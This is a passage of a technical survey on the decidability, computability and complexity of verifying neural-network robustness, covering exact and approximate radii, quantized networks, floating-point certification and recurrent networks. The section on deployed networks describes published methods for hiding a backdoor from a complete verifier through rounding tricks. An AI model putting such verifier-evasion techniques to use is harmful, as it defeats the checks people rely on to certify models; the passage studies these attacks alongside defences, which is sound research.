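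A version of Macintyre and Wilkie's theorem covers the real exponential field with sine and cosine restricted to a bounded interval. That theory is also decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true for complex numbers. Under the conjecture, an algorithm can answer every local robustness query for a sine network with rational weights and a finite ε, but it cannot always determine whether the radius is finite if the network also contains squaring units.

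## Approximating the radius, and when even that fails

No known algorithm provably computes the exact radius of every sigmoid network, and for GELU networks even a proof of Schanuel's conjecture would not provide one. But an algorithm that can approximate a network's scores can also approximate its radius, unless the margin touches zero without becoming negative or the label never changes.

### Computable numbers and functions

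A real number is computable if an algorithm can approximate it to any requested precision. The rational numbers, √2, π and e are all computable. A function f is computable if an algorithm can approximate f(x) to any requested precision from sufficiently precise approximations of x. Every computable function is continuous, because the algorithm uses only finitely many digits of x and its answer must also be correct for every other input with those digits.

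Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) list addition, multiplication, max, exp and sin among the computable functions in *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, and combining computable functions gives another computable function. A network with computable weights and a computable activation function therefore has computable scores, as Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) note in *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*. This covers networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, GELU, sine and polynomial units.

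Approximations can confirm that a computable number is not zero, but if the number is zero, they never rule out some tiny nonzero value.

No other method can avoid this problem. For a Turing machine M, let s = 2^(−t) if M halts after t steps, and s = 0 if M never halts. We can approximate s within 2^(−i) by simulating M for i steps and outputting 2^(−t) if M halts after t of them, or 0 if it doesn't halt. So s is computable, but deciding whether s = 0 would solve the halting problem. Gao and colleagues use nearly the same number to prove that equality with zero is undecidable.

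This affects the classifier itself, because its label jumps at the decision boundary. Boche and colleagues show that no algorithm can compute the label at every real input in a connected region unless the label is constant there. Adding a class for "undecided" inputs doesn't help, because the label then jumps at the edge of that class. For the same reason, no algorithm can decide exactly where in the region an approximate classifier is right, unless the classifier is right everywhere or nowhere in it. The problem does not arise when a gap separates the classes. For example, if one class lies between 0 and 1 and the other between 2 and 3, comparing the input with 1.5 always gives the right label.

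### The smallest margin in a ball

Let m(ε) be the smallest margin on the closed ball of radius ε around x0. This number is computable, even though the ball contains infinitely many points. Because the margin is a computable function and the ball is closed and bounded, an algorithm can find a grid fine enough that every point in the ball has nearly the same margin as some grid point. It then approximates the margin at each grid point and takes the smallest result.

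The method is far too slow to use. Suppose the margin changes by at most 10 times the ℓ∞ distance moved, and we want to compute m(0.1) to within 0.01 for an image with 784 pixels. Every point must then be within 0.001 of a grid point, which requires 100 values per pixel and 10^1568 grid points in total.

The scores must also be defined on the whole closed ball. Gao and colleagues' companion paper, *Delta-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (2012), states this condition for functions in general. A layer that divides by the standard deviation of its inputs violates the condition where those inputs are all equal, because the standard deviation there is zero. Designers usually avoid this by adding a small constant to the denominator.

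An algorithm may be able to compute the smallest margin in a ball even though no algorithm can compute an input that has it. According to *Computability and Analysis, a Historical Approach* (2016), Andrzej Grzegorczyk asked whether every computable function on the interval from 0 to 1 reaches its maximum at a computable point. Daniel Lacombe and Ernst Specker showed that some do not. Even then, a fine enough grid contains inputs whose margins are as close to the minimum as we like.

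Approximating m(ε) settles every robustness query except those where m(ε) is exactly zero, the same exception as in the searches described earlier for sigmoid networks.

### Searching from both sides

Assume that the margin at x0 is positive. As before, we search the rational inputs for ones with a negative margin. The distance from x0 to each one we find is an upper bound on the strict radius, and because the margin is continuous, the smallest distance found so far converges to the strict radius as the search continues.

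We bound the radius from below by listing the positive rational numbers r and approximating m(r) for each. If m(r) is positive, the ball of radius r contains no ties, so r is a lower bound on the tie-inclusive radius. Every r below the tie-inclusive radius eventually passes this test, because a continuous margin reaches its smallest value on a closed ball, and that value is positive if the ball contains no ties. The lower bounds therefore converge to the tie-inclusive radius.

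We run both searches side by side and stop when the best upper and lower bounds differ by less than δ. If the strict and tie-inclusive radii are equal and finite, the procedure always stops, so the radius is computable for any computable activation function.

The classifier's radius always lies between the two radii, so whenever the algorithm halts, its answer is correct. We therefore don't have to know in advance that the two radii are equal. If they differ, the algorithm may run forever, but its bounds still converge to them.

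Approximating the radius requires it to be finite, because a label change can be arbitrarily far away. For example, the margin 1 − s·x has radius 2^t at x0 = 0 if M halts after t steps, and an infinite radius if M never halts. The strict and tie-inclusive radii agree in both cases, but no algorithm can decide which case holds. This problem does not arise when the inputs come from a closed and bounded set, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 1. If the margin is positive on the whole set, approximating its minimum will confirm that it is positive.

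The two radii differ exactly when the margin has a local minimum at every nearest tie. Adding a constant b to the score of class c shows that this is rare. Lowering b can only make the two radii smaller, and the radius jumps at any value of b where they differ. A quantity that only decreases has at most countably many jumps, so if we draw b at random from a continuous distribution, the two radii agree with probability 1. This supports Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's view that a tie without a change of label is extremely unlikely.

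*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) approximates the radius on a grid with spacing τ. If the gap between the top two scores is large enough at every grid point, the distance to the nearest grid point with another label exceeds the radius by at most τ/2 in ℓ∞, or √n·τ/2 in ℓ2, where n is the number of inputs.

This condition usually fails near a decision boundary, where the gap is small. In ℓ1 and ℓ2 with two or more inputs, it cannot hold at both of two neighboring grid points with different labels, because the midpoint between them would need both labels. The condition can still certify a smaller ball that contains no label changes.

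### Classifiers that may give no answer

*A Computability Perspective on (Verified) Machine Learning* (Crook, Morgan and colleagues, 2021) proves similar results for classifiers of any kind, including random forests and support vector machines. In its definition, a classifier either outputs a class or runs forever. A support vector machine, for example, outputs a different class on each side of a flat boundary and runs forever on the boundary itself. Such a classifier can be computable because it never has to recognize that a point lies exactly on the boundary.

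Their robustness query also has three possible outcomes:

- "Yes" if every input at distance at most ε from x0 gets the same class.
- "No" if some input at distance less than ε gets a different class.
- No answer in all other cases. This happens when the ball contains unclassified inputs but no second class, or when a second class first appears at a distance of exactly ε.

Crook and colleagues prove that this query is computable whenever closed balls are compact, as they are for ordinary vectors in all the usual norms. They use the query to compute an "optimal radius", which is both the largest radius at which the ball has a single class and the smallest at which it contains two.

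They apply the same approach to changes in the training data. One question is whether adding a single training example could change the class of a given input. The answer is computable if the set of possible inputs is compact and the trained classifier depends continuously on the data. In one of their illustrations, adding one point visibly moves the line that a support vector machine draws between two classes.

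### A margin that stays at zero

A small ReLU network shows what can go wrong when the strict and tie-inclusive radii differ. It has one input, x0 = 0, and the margin

g(x) = 1 − x + (1 − s)·ReLU(x − 1) − (1 − s)·ReLU(x − 2),

where s is again 2^(−t) if M halts after t steps and 0 if it never halts. Working out each piece gives:

| Input | Margin | If M halts | If M never halts |
|---|---|---|---|
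| x < 1 | 1 − x | positive | positive |
| 1 < x ≤ 2 | −s(x − 1) | negative | zero |
| x > 2 | 2 − s − x | negative | negative |

The strict radius is 1 if M halts and 2 if it does not. An algorithm that approximated it with an error below 1/2 would solve the halting problem. Replacing ReLU(x − 2) with ReLU(x − 1000) changes the two possible radii to 1 and 1,000, so allowing a larger error doesn't help.

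The search for label changes quickly finds inputs just beyond 2. But if M halts after 1,000 steps, the margin between 1 and 2 is never below −2^(−1000), so the search has to approximate the margin to about 1,000 binary digits before the upper bound can fall below 2. Nothing indicates in advance how long to wait.

The tie-inclusive radius is 1 in both cases, but a similar example makes that radius uncomputable instead. Let the margin be min(|x − 1| + s, 3 − x). If M never halts, the margin is zero at x = 1, so the tie-inclusive radius is 1. If M halts, the margin stays positive until x = 3, so the tie-inclusive radius is 3. The strict radius is 3 whether or not M halts.

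The first example also shows that the radius theorem of Crook and colleagues needs a stronger assumption. The theorem requires the classifier to output some class at inputs in every thin shell around x0. The example meets this condition when s = 0, because every negative input gets class c. But the largest ball with a single class has radius 1, and a second class appears only beyond distance 2. The theorem holds if we also assume that these two distances are equal.

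In these examples, s is either 0 or a power of 1/2, so every weight is rational. The difficulty comes from how the network's description specifies s. If it gives s as a fraction, we can see whether s is zero, and the exact algorithm for ReLU networks finds the radius. But if it gives a program that approximates s, no algorithm can always tell whether s is zero. For sigmoid networks with rational weights, the description gives the weights exactly, but the network's calculations can produce numbers that are hard to compare with zero.

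Finding a point on the decision boundary involves the same problem. Suppose a computable margin is positive at 0 and negative at 1. *Computability and Analysis, a Historical Approach* reports that every such function has a computable zero, but that no single algorithm finds a zero for every function in a certain computable list. If the margin stays very close to zero across an interval, a tiny change in its height can move the crossing from one end of the interval to the other.

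### A single network with an uncomputable radius

Each ReLU network with computable weights has a radius that is either computable or infinite. If we know the right activation pattern and which inequalities hold with equality at the nearest point, we can find that point by solving linear equations. But the halting example shows that no single algorithm works for all such networks.

Even a single network can have an uncomputable radius if its activation function is unusual. Number the Turing machines 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let r_k be 2 minus the sum of 2^(−i) over every machine i among the first k that halts within k steps. As k grows, r_k never increases, and its limit r lies between 1 and 2. Alan Turing observed that a computable sequence of this kind can have an uncomputable limit. The limit r is uncomputable because its binary digits would determine which machines halt.

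Now define the activation function

A(z) = Σ_k 2^(−k)·min(1, ReLU(z − r_k)).

This function is computable because the terms after the k-th sum to at most 2^(−k). It is zero up to r and positive beyond r. A network with the margin ReLU(1 − x) − A(x) therefore has a positive margin below 1, a zero margin from 1 to r, and a negative margin beyond r. Its strict radius at 0 is r, which no algorithm can compute, even one written for this network alone.

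### Accepting either answer in close cases

Many numerical solvers avoid these difficulties by allowing a small error. Gao and colleagues developed a theory of what such solvers can guarantee. One of their motivations was the computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, which required checking thousands of nonlinear inequalities.

They consider statements with computable functions in which every variable ranges over a bounded interval. Given such a statement and a rational δ > 0, their algorithm always halts and answers either that the statement is true or that it becomes false when every inequality must hold with a margin of at least δ. If both answers are correct, the algorithm may give either one. Problems that an algorithm can solve in this sense are called δ-decidable.

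For a robustness query, the statement is "every input in the ball has a positive margin". The algorithm approximates m(ε) to within δ/4 and compares the result with δ/2, so it never has to decide whether a number is exactly zero. If the result is at least δ/2, then m(ε) is at least δ/4, so the ball is robust. Otherwise, m(ε) is less than 3δ/4, so some input in the ball has a margin below δ.

To handle more complicated statements, Gao and colleagues replace "for every" and "and" with minimums, and "there exists" and "or" with maximums. Detecting a backdoor, for instance, then means finding the maximum, over all triggers, of the target class's smallest margin over all inputs. The gap version of backdoor detection is therefore decidable even with real-valued triggers, as long as the triggers and inputs come from bounded intervals.

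This works only if the variables are bounded. A tolerance does not help in the earlier example with margin 1 − s·x, because the margin falls arbitrarily far below zero if M halts and stays at 1 otherwise. Local robustness queries always meet the requirement because the ball has a finite radius. Ivanov and colleagues point out that reachability for sigmoid networks of any depth is δ-decidable, whether or not Schanuel's conjecture is true.

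### The gap version is still NP-complete

Isac and colleagues cite an earlier proof that reachability with an error tolerance is NP-complete for networks with Lipschitz-continuous activation functions, such as ReLU and sigmoid. Bournez and colleagues prove that the problem stays NP-complete even if no layer has more than six units.

Their version, δ-robust verification, takes a region of inputs and a target region of outputs. The answer must be "yes" if some input produces an output within δ of the target, and "no" if every output is more than 2δ away. Otherwise, either answer is acceptable. For robustness, the target is the set of score vectors in which a rival class j scores at least as high as c. When c is ahead, the distance from a score vector to this target is (f_c − f_j)/√2, so an output within δ of the target has a margin of at most √2·δ.

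The theorem applies to activation functions that meet three conditions:

- The function is continuous and not a polynomial.
- It has a continuous derivative near some point, and the derivative there is not zero.
- An algorithm can compute the function, and a bound on its slope on any bounded interval, in polynomial time.

These conditions cover tanh, sigmoid, GELU, Swish, ELU and softplus, as well as ReLU. They do not cover softmax or attention layers, which Bournez and colleagues leave for future work.

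The problem is in NP because a suitable input can serve as the proof of a "yes" answer. A checker computes the output to within δ/4 and accepts if the result is within 3δ/2 of the target. If the true output is within δ of the target, the computed one is within 5δ/4, so the checker accepts. If the true output is more than 2δ away, the computed one is more than 7δ/4 away, so the checker rejects.

The proof that the problem is NP-hard starts from the ReLU network with four units per layer, which simulates a Turing machine, and approximates it using the new activation function. Four units carry the current values forward, and two more approximate the ReLU.

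A smooth unit can carry a value forward because a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance. The sigmoid σ has value 1/2 and slope 1/4 at 0, so 4(σ(hz) − 1/2)/h is close to z when h is small. For h = 0.1 and z = 1, the expression is about 0.999. With enough precision in every layer, the total error stays below δ/4, which is small enough to keep the "yes" and "no" cases distinguishable.

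For sigmoid networks, allowing a tolerance turns a problem that may be undecidable into an NP-complete one, which is still hard in the worst case.

### What a tolerance on outputs implies about the radius

A small tolerance on the margin does not guarantee a small error in the radius. If the algorithm returns that the ball of radius ε is robust, the true radius is greater than ε. But if it returns that some input has a margin below δ, the nearest label change may be far away. Suppose the margin falls from 1 at x0 = 0 to 0.001 near x = 1, stays there until x = 1,000, and then becomes negative. With δ = 0.01, the algorithm cannot certify the ball of radius 1, even though the true radius is about 1,000.

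Bisecting with these queries therefore gives a certified lower bound on the radius, though it may be much smaller than the radius. Apart from the bisection error, this bound is at least D(δ), the distance from x0 to the nearest input with a margin of at most δ. As δ shrinks, D(δ) approaches the tie-inclusive radius, but we may not know how small δ must be to reach a given accuracy.

We can convert a tolerance on the margin into a tolerance on the radius if we know that the margin falls steeply enough near the decision boundary. Suppose we know a κ > 0 such that, from any input with a margin between 0 and δ, we can reach a negative margin by moving only slightly more than δ/κ. Then D(δ) is at most δ/κ below the strict radius. For the linear classifier with w = (3, 4), κ is 5 in ℓ2, so a tolerance of 0.01 on the margin gives an error of at most 0.002 in the radius. A Lipschitz constant cannot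 replace κ because it gives an upper bound on how fast the margin falls, and we need a lower bound.

We can instead put the tolerance on the distance. Given ε and η > 0, we run the two searches until one confirms that the radius is greater than ε or the other confirms that it is less than ε + η. If the strict and tie-inclusive radii agree, at least one of these statements is true, so the algorithm halts. The radii disagree in the halting example with s = 0. With ε = 1.2 and η = 0.5, the algorithm then runs forever, because the lower bounds never exceed 1 and the upper bounds never fall below 2.

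## Finite-precision arithmetic: always decidable, but a different radius

For a sigmoid network, no known algorithm can always compare the real-valued margin with zero. A deployed network computes only an approximation of that margin, because finite-width arithmetic rounds the result of every operation. In this arithmetic, a feedforward network has only finitely many possible inputs, so an algorithm can find the radius by trying them all. This radius can be larger or smaller than that of the same network over the real numbers.

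### Trying every input

The machine radius is the distance from x0 to the nearest representable input that the deployed program labels differently from x0. An algorithm can compute it by listing the representable inputs in order of distance from x0, running the program on each, and stopping at the first one with a different label. If every representable input has the same label as x0, the machine radius is infinite.

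This works for every activation function. Software computes exp, sine or the error function with a short routine of basic operations that always halts, so decidability no longer depends on Schanuel's conjecture. Ties cause no difficulty either, because the program can check exactly whether two stored scores are equal and has a rule for picking a class when they are.

The network's description does have to include the routine. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, note that the behavior of functions such as tanh in C programs depends on how the math library implements them. The same network can therefore have different machine radii on two computers.

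Enumeration is infeasible for images. As noted earlier, 3^784 images lie within one gray level of a digit image. If each of the 784 pixels is instead a 32-bit floating-point number between 0 and 1, it has about a billion possible values, so there are about 10^7077 possible images.

A function of a single 32-bit variable has only about 4.3 billion inputs, so a computer can check them all. Manino and colleagues used this brute-force method to establish the correct answers for the activation functions in their benchmark. One of these is SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases over the real numbers. In 32-bit floating point, however, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029, because 1 + x rounds up at the second point and makes the quotient too small.

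### The complexity of quantized verification

Quantization means running a network in low-precision arithmetic, often with 8 bits or fewer per number. Alsmann and colleagues classify the complexity of verifying quantized ReLU networks by how the problem describes the number format and what the specification can express. The weights may already be stored in the format, or they may be rational numbers, with the bit width for running the network given separately. A linear specification consists of linear inequalities on the inputs and outputs. A bit-vector specification can also apply "and", "or" and "not" to the individual bits of a number.

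| Network and format | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already stored in the format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Fixed-point, width given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Floating-point with constant exponent width, precision given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| General floating-point, widths given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP |

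If the weights are already stored in the format, one can check a violating input by running the network, so the input itself is a short proof of the violation. The proof for rational weights had to use an activation pattern instead. The problem is still NP-hard because the gadgets that encode 3-SAT use only the constants 0, 1/2 and 1, and their sums never exceed the number of clauses, so a format with enough bits for these sums computes them without rounding. Local robustness queries in ℓ1 and ℓ∞ need only linear specifications, so quantization does not change their worst-case complexity.

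When the width is a separate input, numbers can be exponentially longer than the description of their format. A width of one million bits takes seven digits to write down. Alsmann and colleagues prove that linear specifications remain NP-complete in this case, assuming that rounding the weights to the format takes polynomial time. This assumption is reasonable for real hardware, but it excludes writing out 1/3 to exponentially many digits.

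Bit-vector specifications can use such long numbers, and Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* that verification with these specifications is PSPACE-hard. They translate logical formulas into verification problems. Each true-or-false variable in a formula is introduced by "for every" or "there exists", in any order. If k variables are introduced by "for every", they have 2^k combinations of values, and the construction uses numbers with one bit for each combination.

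In the formula "for every u there exists v such that u and v differ", k = 1, so each number has two bits. The network outputs the constant 01 for u, which lists both values of u, and the network's input determines the two bits for v. The specification requires the two outputs to differ in every bit. Setting v to 10 satisfies this, so the formula is true. If "there exists v" came first, v could not depend on u, so the network could output only 00 or 11 for v. Neither differs from 01 in both bits, so that formula is false.

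Alsmann and colleagues show that polynomial memory is enough for fixed-point arithmetic by constructing an automaton that reads the numbers bit by bit, starting with the least significant. It tracks its position, the carries, the rounding and which ReLU units are on. This information stays short even when the numbers are exponentially long, so an algorithm can search the automaton's states without storing them all. Floating-point addition is harder because it first shifts one number to align it with the other, and the automaton must store the bits in between. If the exponent width is constant, the shift is bounded by a constant. Otherwise the shift can be exponentially long, and the best known upper bound is NEXP.

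Alsmann and colleagues point out that the 2020 paper by Henzinger and colleagues proves only a lower bound, though many readers have taken it to mean that quantization raises the complexity of verification from NP-complete to PSPACE-complete. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the increase to the richer specification language. Henzinger and colleagues had attributed it to the networks, since deciding whether a bit-vector formula has a solution is only NP-complete, but they also acknowledged that their logic can express more than the linear conditions most specifications use.

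The complexity of verification increases only when a specification can address individual bits of exponentially long numbers. The problem stays NP-complete with bit-vector specifications if the weights are already stored in the quantized format, and with separately given bit widths if the specifications are linear. A robustness query for an 8-bit image classifier needs neither bit-level specifications nor exponentially long numbers.

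Quantization can still make verification slower in practice. A ReLU unit has two linear pieces over the real numbers, but rounding turns it into a step function, and the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of bits. Splitting the network into linear pieces is then inefficient, so Henzinger and colleagues encode the arithmetic as a logical formula over bits. They first bound the range of every unit, which lets them simplify units that are always on or always off.

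They tested this on a 6-bit digit classifier with 52,650 parameters. In ℓ∞, their solver settled all 99 queries at radius 1, 94 of 99 at radius 2, and 54 of 97 at radius 4. An earlier encoding with the same underlying solver settled 92, 20 and 1 of these queries, respectively. A radius of 4 allows up to 9^784 (about 10^748) inputs, so a solver can settle a query without trying more than a tiny fraction of them.

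### How the machine radius differs

Limiting the inputs to a grid can make the radius larger. Take the earlier margin

g(x) = 2 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 − x2)

at x0 = (0, 0), and suppose that both inputs must be multiples of 1/4 but the arithmetic is exact. Over the real numbers the ℓ∞ radius is 1/2, but the grid has no point just beyond the tie at (1/2, −1/2). No grid point within distance 1/2 has a negative margin, and the next candidate, (3/4, −3/4), has margin −1. The strict radius on the grid is therefore 3/4.

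The tie-inclusive radius is still 1/2, because the tie lies on the grid. With a step of 1/255, the spacing of 8-bit pixel values, 1/2 is no longer a grid point, and both radii become 128/255, or about 0.502.

A grid can only remove counterexamples, so if the network's own arithmetic is exact, a robustness proof over the real numbers remains valid. Rounding inside the network can create new counterexamples. Let B = 2^25 and consider the margin

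g(x) = 1/2 − (x − ((x + B) − B)).

Over the real numbers, B cancels, so the margin is 1/2 everywhere and the radius is infinite. In 32-bit floating point, the first number after B is B + 4, so for x between 0 and 2, x + B rounds to B, and subtracting B leaves 0. The computed margin is then 1/2 − x, which is negative from the first representable number above 1/2. For negative x, the margin first drops below zero just below −1. The strict machine radius at x0 = 0 is therefore 1/2 + 2^(−24).

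If the program computes x + (B − B) instead, the margin is always 1/2 and the machine radius is infinite. In 64-bit floating point, numbers just above B are only 2^(−27) apart, so the margin stays close to 1/2 for all x between −1 and 1 even in the original order. An attacker could use such a term to change the label on some systems and not on others. A verifier that is correct for real arithmetic would certify the network for every ε.

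### Proofs that fail on deployed networks

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for such failures in ordinary trained networks. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier that translates a ReLU network into linear constraints with binary variables. They adjusted each test image's brightness until the verifier barely certified the image as robust. They then found an image in the ball with a margin close to zero and made tiny random changes to it, hoping that rounding would push the margin below zero.

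Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 images from each of two datasets, with five implementations of convolution, and found counterexamples in 82 of the 320 cases. The implementations perform the same sums in different ways, so each has its own counterexamples. They found counterexamples in 32 of the 64 cases for Winograd convolution, which is faster but has larger rounding errors, and in 8 to 18 of the 64 cases for each of the others. Because they chose images at the limit of what the verifier would accept, these figures do not measure how often proofs fail for ordinary images.

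Verifiers with less precise bounds are harder to exploit in this way. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the adjusted ones. Jia and Rinard could still mislead it by choosing the network's weights. When all ReLU units in a layer are always on, the verifier merges that layer with the next one to save time. The merged layer computes the same function over the real numbers but rounds differently from the two layers in the deployed network.

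Rounding in the verifier can produce a wrong result even when the deployed network computes the right answer. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 10^20 + 2020 − 10^20 gives 0 when computed from left to right, while 10^20 − 10^20 + 2020 gives 2020. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes a unit that computes ω − ω + 1, where ω is larger than 2^53. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1. MIPVerify passes the constraints to an optimization solver, which can combine the numbers in another order and get 0, which makes the unit appear to be always off.

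They used this unit to hide a backdoor in a digit classifier. Whenever the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network changes its answer to the next digit. Every test image is within 0.05 of an image that activates the backdoor, so at radius 0.1 the verifier should have reported a possible error on all of them. It reported possible errors on 4.38% of them, the same as for the original network.

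Exact arithmetic in the verifier prevents this kind of error but not errors from the network's own rounding. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified certifier that computes only with exact fractions. The certifier certifies an input at radius ε if its margin exceeds L·ε, where L bounds how fast the margin can change in real arithmetic. For three naturally trained 32-bit networks, Murray found counterexamples to the certificates, but only at ℓ2 radii between about 4 × 10^(−8) and 2 × 10^(−6). At the radii normally used for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, a search over images with 8-bit pixel values found none.

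Murray then added 10^6 to every unit in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and adjusted the output layer to cancel the effect. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. A search found counterexamples for 24 of them. After similar changes to the other two networks, it found counterexamples for 2.5% and 7.9% of the certified images. These are minimum figures, since the search can miss counterexamples.

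For naturally trained 32-bit networks, rounding seems to matter only when an image is extremely close to the limit of certification. This isn't reassuring if the network comes from someone with a reason to deceive the verifier. Lower precision makes the problem worse. When Murray ran the same three networks in 16-bit arithmetic, the radii of the counterexamples rose to between about 0.0004 and 0.009.

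### Accounting for rounding

Jia and Rinard warn that proving robustness over the real numbers at ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999 does not guarantee robustness in finite-precision arithmetic. In the example with B = 2^25, a proof over the real numbers holds for every ε, but the machine radius is about 1/2, so no small reduction in ε would be enough.

Zombori and colleagues propose adding a little random noise to the weights before verification, so that the two copies of ω no longer cancel. About half the time, this permanently disables the backdoor. With relative noise of 10^(−9), the classifier's accuracy was unchanged, and when the backdoor still worked, the verifier found it for 98.3% of the test images. They propose this defense only against their own attack and expect other numerical attacks to be possible.

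Murray's method bounds the rounding error and subtracts it from the margin. It certifies an input x0 if, for every rival class,

ĝ(x0) − L·ε − E_0 − E_ball > 0.

Here ĝ(x0) is the computed margin between the original class and the rival, E_0 bounds its rounding error at x0, and E_ball bounds the rounding error at every input in the ball. Both error terms are necessary because L applies only to the real-number margin. We use E_0 to bound the real margin at x0 from the computed one, L to bound the real margin elsewhere in the ball, and E_ball to bound the computed margin there. In the example with B = 2^25, L is 0 and the margin at x0 is 1/2, but adding B can cause a rounding error of up to 2, so this kind of check would not certify a ball of radius 2.

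The method computes error bounds layer by layer, adding each layer's rounding error to the error inherited from earlier layers. It also checks that no number becomes too large for the format. In 32-bit arithmetic, the error in a sum of 784 products is at most about 0.005% of the sum of their absolute values, apart from a tiny term for numbers close to zero. In 16-bit arithmetic, the bound is about 47%, and certification becomes infeasible. These bounds hold for any order of addition, so the certificate remains valid on hardware that adds the products in a different order.

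On 32-bit networks, Murray's certifier takes milliseconds per input and rejected every certificate for which the searches had found a counterexample. It certified nearly as many correctly classified inputs as the real-number check, except on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs. There, comparing the network's 32-bit results with a 64-bit run recovered most of the lost certifications. The theory assumes that evaluating the activation function causes no rounding, which is true of ReLU but not of sigmoid or tanh.

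Another approach is to verify the executed code, including every rounding step. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases, an incorrect one in 3%, and none in the rest. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

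Zombori and colleagues argue that reliable verification must specify both the number format and the order of operations. On parallel hardware the order can vary from run to run, so one network can have several machine radii, and a proof must cover every order that might occur. There are finitely many orders, so the smallest of these radii is still computable.

One can also design the network so that the order of summation doesn't affect the result. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting activations to multiples of some number s0 and weights to multiples of s1. Every exact sum of products is then a multiple of s0·s1. If the implementation's error is always less than half of s0·s1, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple gives the exact sum.

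Integer arithmetic achieves the same thing directly as long as the sums fit in the available bits. Adding 784 products of 8-bit numbers requires at most 27 bits, by a formula from Henzinger and colleagues. A 32-bit register can therefore hold the sum exactly, whatever the order of addition. The network still rounds when it converts the sum back to 8 bits, but in a fixed way that a verifier can reproduce exactly.

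## Computations of unbounded length: recurrent networks, transformers, graphs and control loops

A feedforward network performs the same list of operations on every input, so one formula can describe its whole computation. Other systems have no fixed limit on the length of their computations, because a recurrent network or a controller may repeat its operations forever, and transformers and graph networks accept inputs of any size. Many questions about these systems are undecidable in exact arithmetic, but those questions usually concern infinitely many inputs or an unlimited number of steps, and a local robustness query often involves neither.

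### Storing a tape in one number

Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in 1991 that a recurrent network with a fixed number of units can simulate any Turing machine by storing the machine's infinite tape in the digits of a number.

Binary digits would not work. The tapes 0, 1, 1, 1, … and 1, 0, 0, 0, … would both give the number 1/2, and a function that reads the first digit would have to jump at 1/2, which a continuous function cannot do. Siegelmann and Sontag used the base-4 encoding described earlier, with the digit 1 standing for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. A number that starts with 1 lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and one that starts with 3 lies between 3/4 and 1, so a few ReLU units can read the first digit. Bournez and colleagues use the function

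lead(x) = 1 + 8·ReLU(x − 1/2) − 8·ReLU(x − 3/4),

which is exactly 1 on the lower range and exactly 3 on the upper one. Computing 4x − lead(x) deletes the first digit, and computing (x + a)/4 puts a new digit a in front.

For example, the symbols 0, 1, 1 become 0.133 in base 4, which is 31/64. This is less than 1/2, so the first digit is 1. Deleting that digit gives 4 · 31/64 − 1 = 15/16, which is 0.33 in base 4.

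Two numbers of this kind hold the whole tape. One lists the cells to the left of the machine's head, nearest first, and the other lists the cells from the head onward. To move the head to the right, the network deletes the first digit of the second number and adds the newly written digit to the front of the first. The machine has finitely many internal states, so a fixed set of ReLU units can select the correct rule at each step.

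The simulation needs exact arithmetic, because every deletion multiplies any error by 4. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits, enough for about 26 base-4 digits. With a fixed number of bits, the network has finitely many states, so its behavior is decidable, as explained earlier.

### Detecting invalid tapes

Most points in the input region of a verification query do not encode a tape. For example, 1/8 is 0.02 in base 4, which contains two forbidden digits. A network cannot fix this by first converting each point into a valid encoding. There is a gap between any two valid encodings, so a continuous function that maps a convex region into them must be constant.

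Bournez and colleagues detect invalid points instead. Their network, with four units per layer, maps four numbers between 0 and 1 to four new ones. Two of the numbers hold the tape and the machine's state, one is for temporary results, and the last is the flag for invalid digits, which starts at 0. Before each simulated step, the network computes err(4x) for each half of the tape, where

err(z) = ReLU(1 − z) + ReLU(1/2 − |z − 5/2|).

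For z between 0 and 4, the error err(z) is zero exactly when z is between 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4, that is, when the first digit of x is allowed. If the error is larger than the flag, the network raises the flag to match it. At x = 1/8 the error is err(1/2) = 1/2, so the flag rises to 1/2 and never falls. The target region requires a flag of 0, so this run never reaches it.

No finite ReLU network can check all the digits at once, because the set where such a network outputs zero is a finite union of flat-sided regions. Checking one digit per step is enough because each deletion brings the next digit to the front. The flag therefore covers every digit before the simulated machine reads it, and digits the machine never reads do not matter.

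### How the cost grows with the number of steps

Consider the following problem. Given a ReLU network that maps four numbers to four numbers, a box of starting points and a target box, decide whether repeated application of the network takes some starting point into the target. Bournez and colleagues prove that the difficulty depends on the limit T on the number of steps:

- If the input gives T in unary, as a string of T marks, the problem is NP-complete.
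- If the input gives T in binary, the problem is NEXP-complete.
- If there is no limit, the problem is undecidable.

If T is written in unary, the input has length at least T, so one can unroll the repetitions into a feedforward network of polynomial size. The activation pattern of that network is a short proof that the target is reachable.

A limit of 2^100 steps takes only 101 binary digits to write down, but unrolling that many steps gives an enormous network. The starting point can also hold exponentially many digits for the simulated machine to read. Searching for a suitable starting point therefore means searching for an exponentially long proof. This makes the problem NEXP-complete, so it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

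Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable even when the box of starting points contains a single point. That point encodes a machine with an empty input, and the network reaches the target exactly when the machine halts. The problem is still semi-decidable, because an algorithm can confirm that a target is reachable by unrolling the network for one step, two steps and so on.

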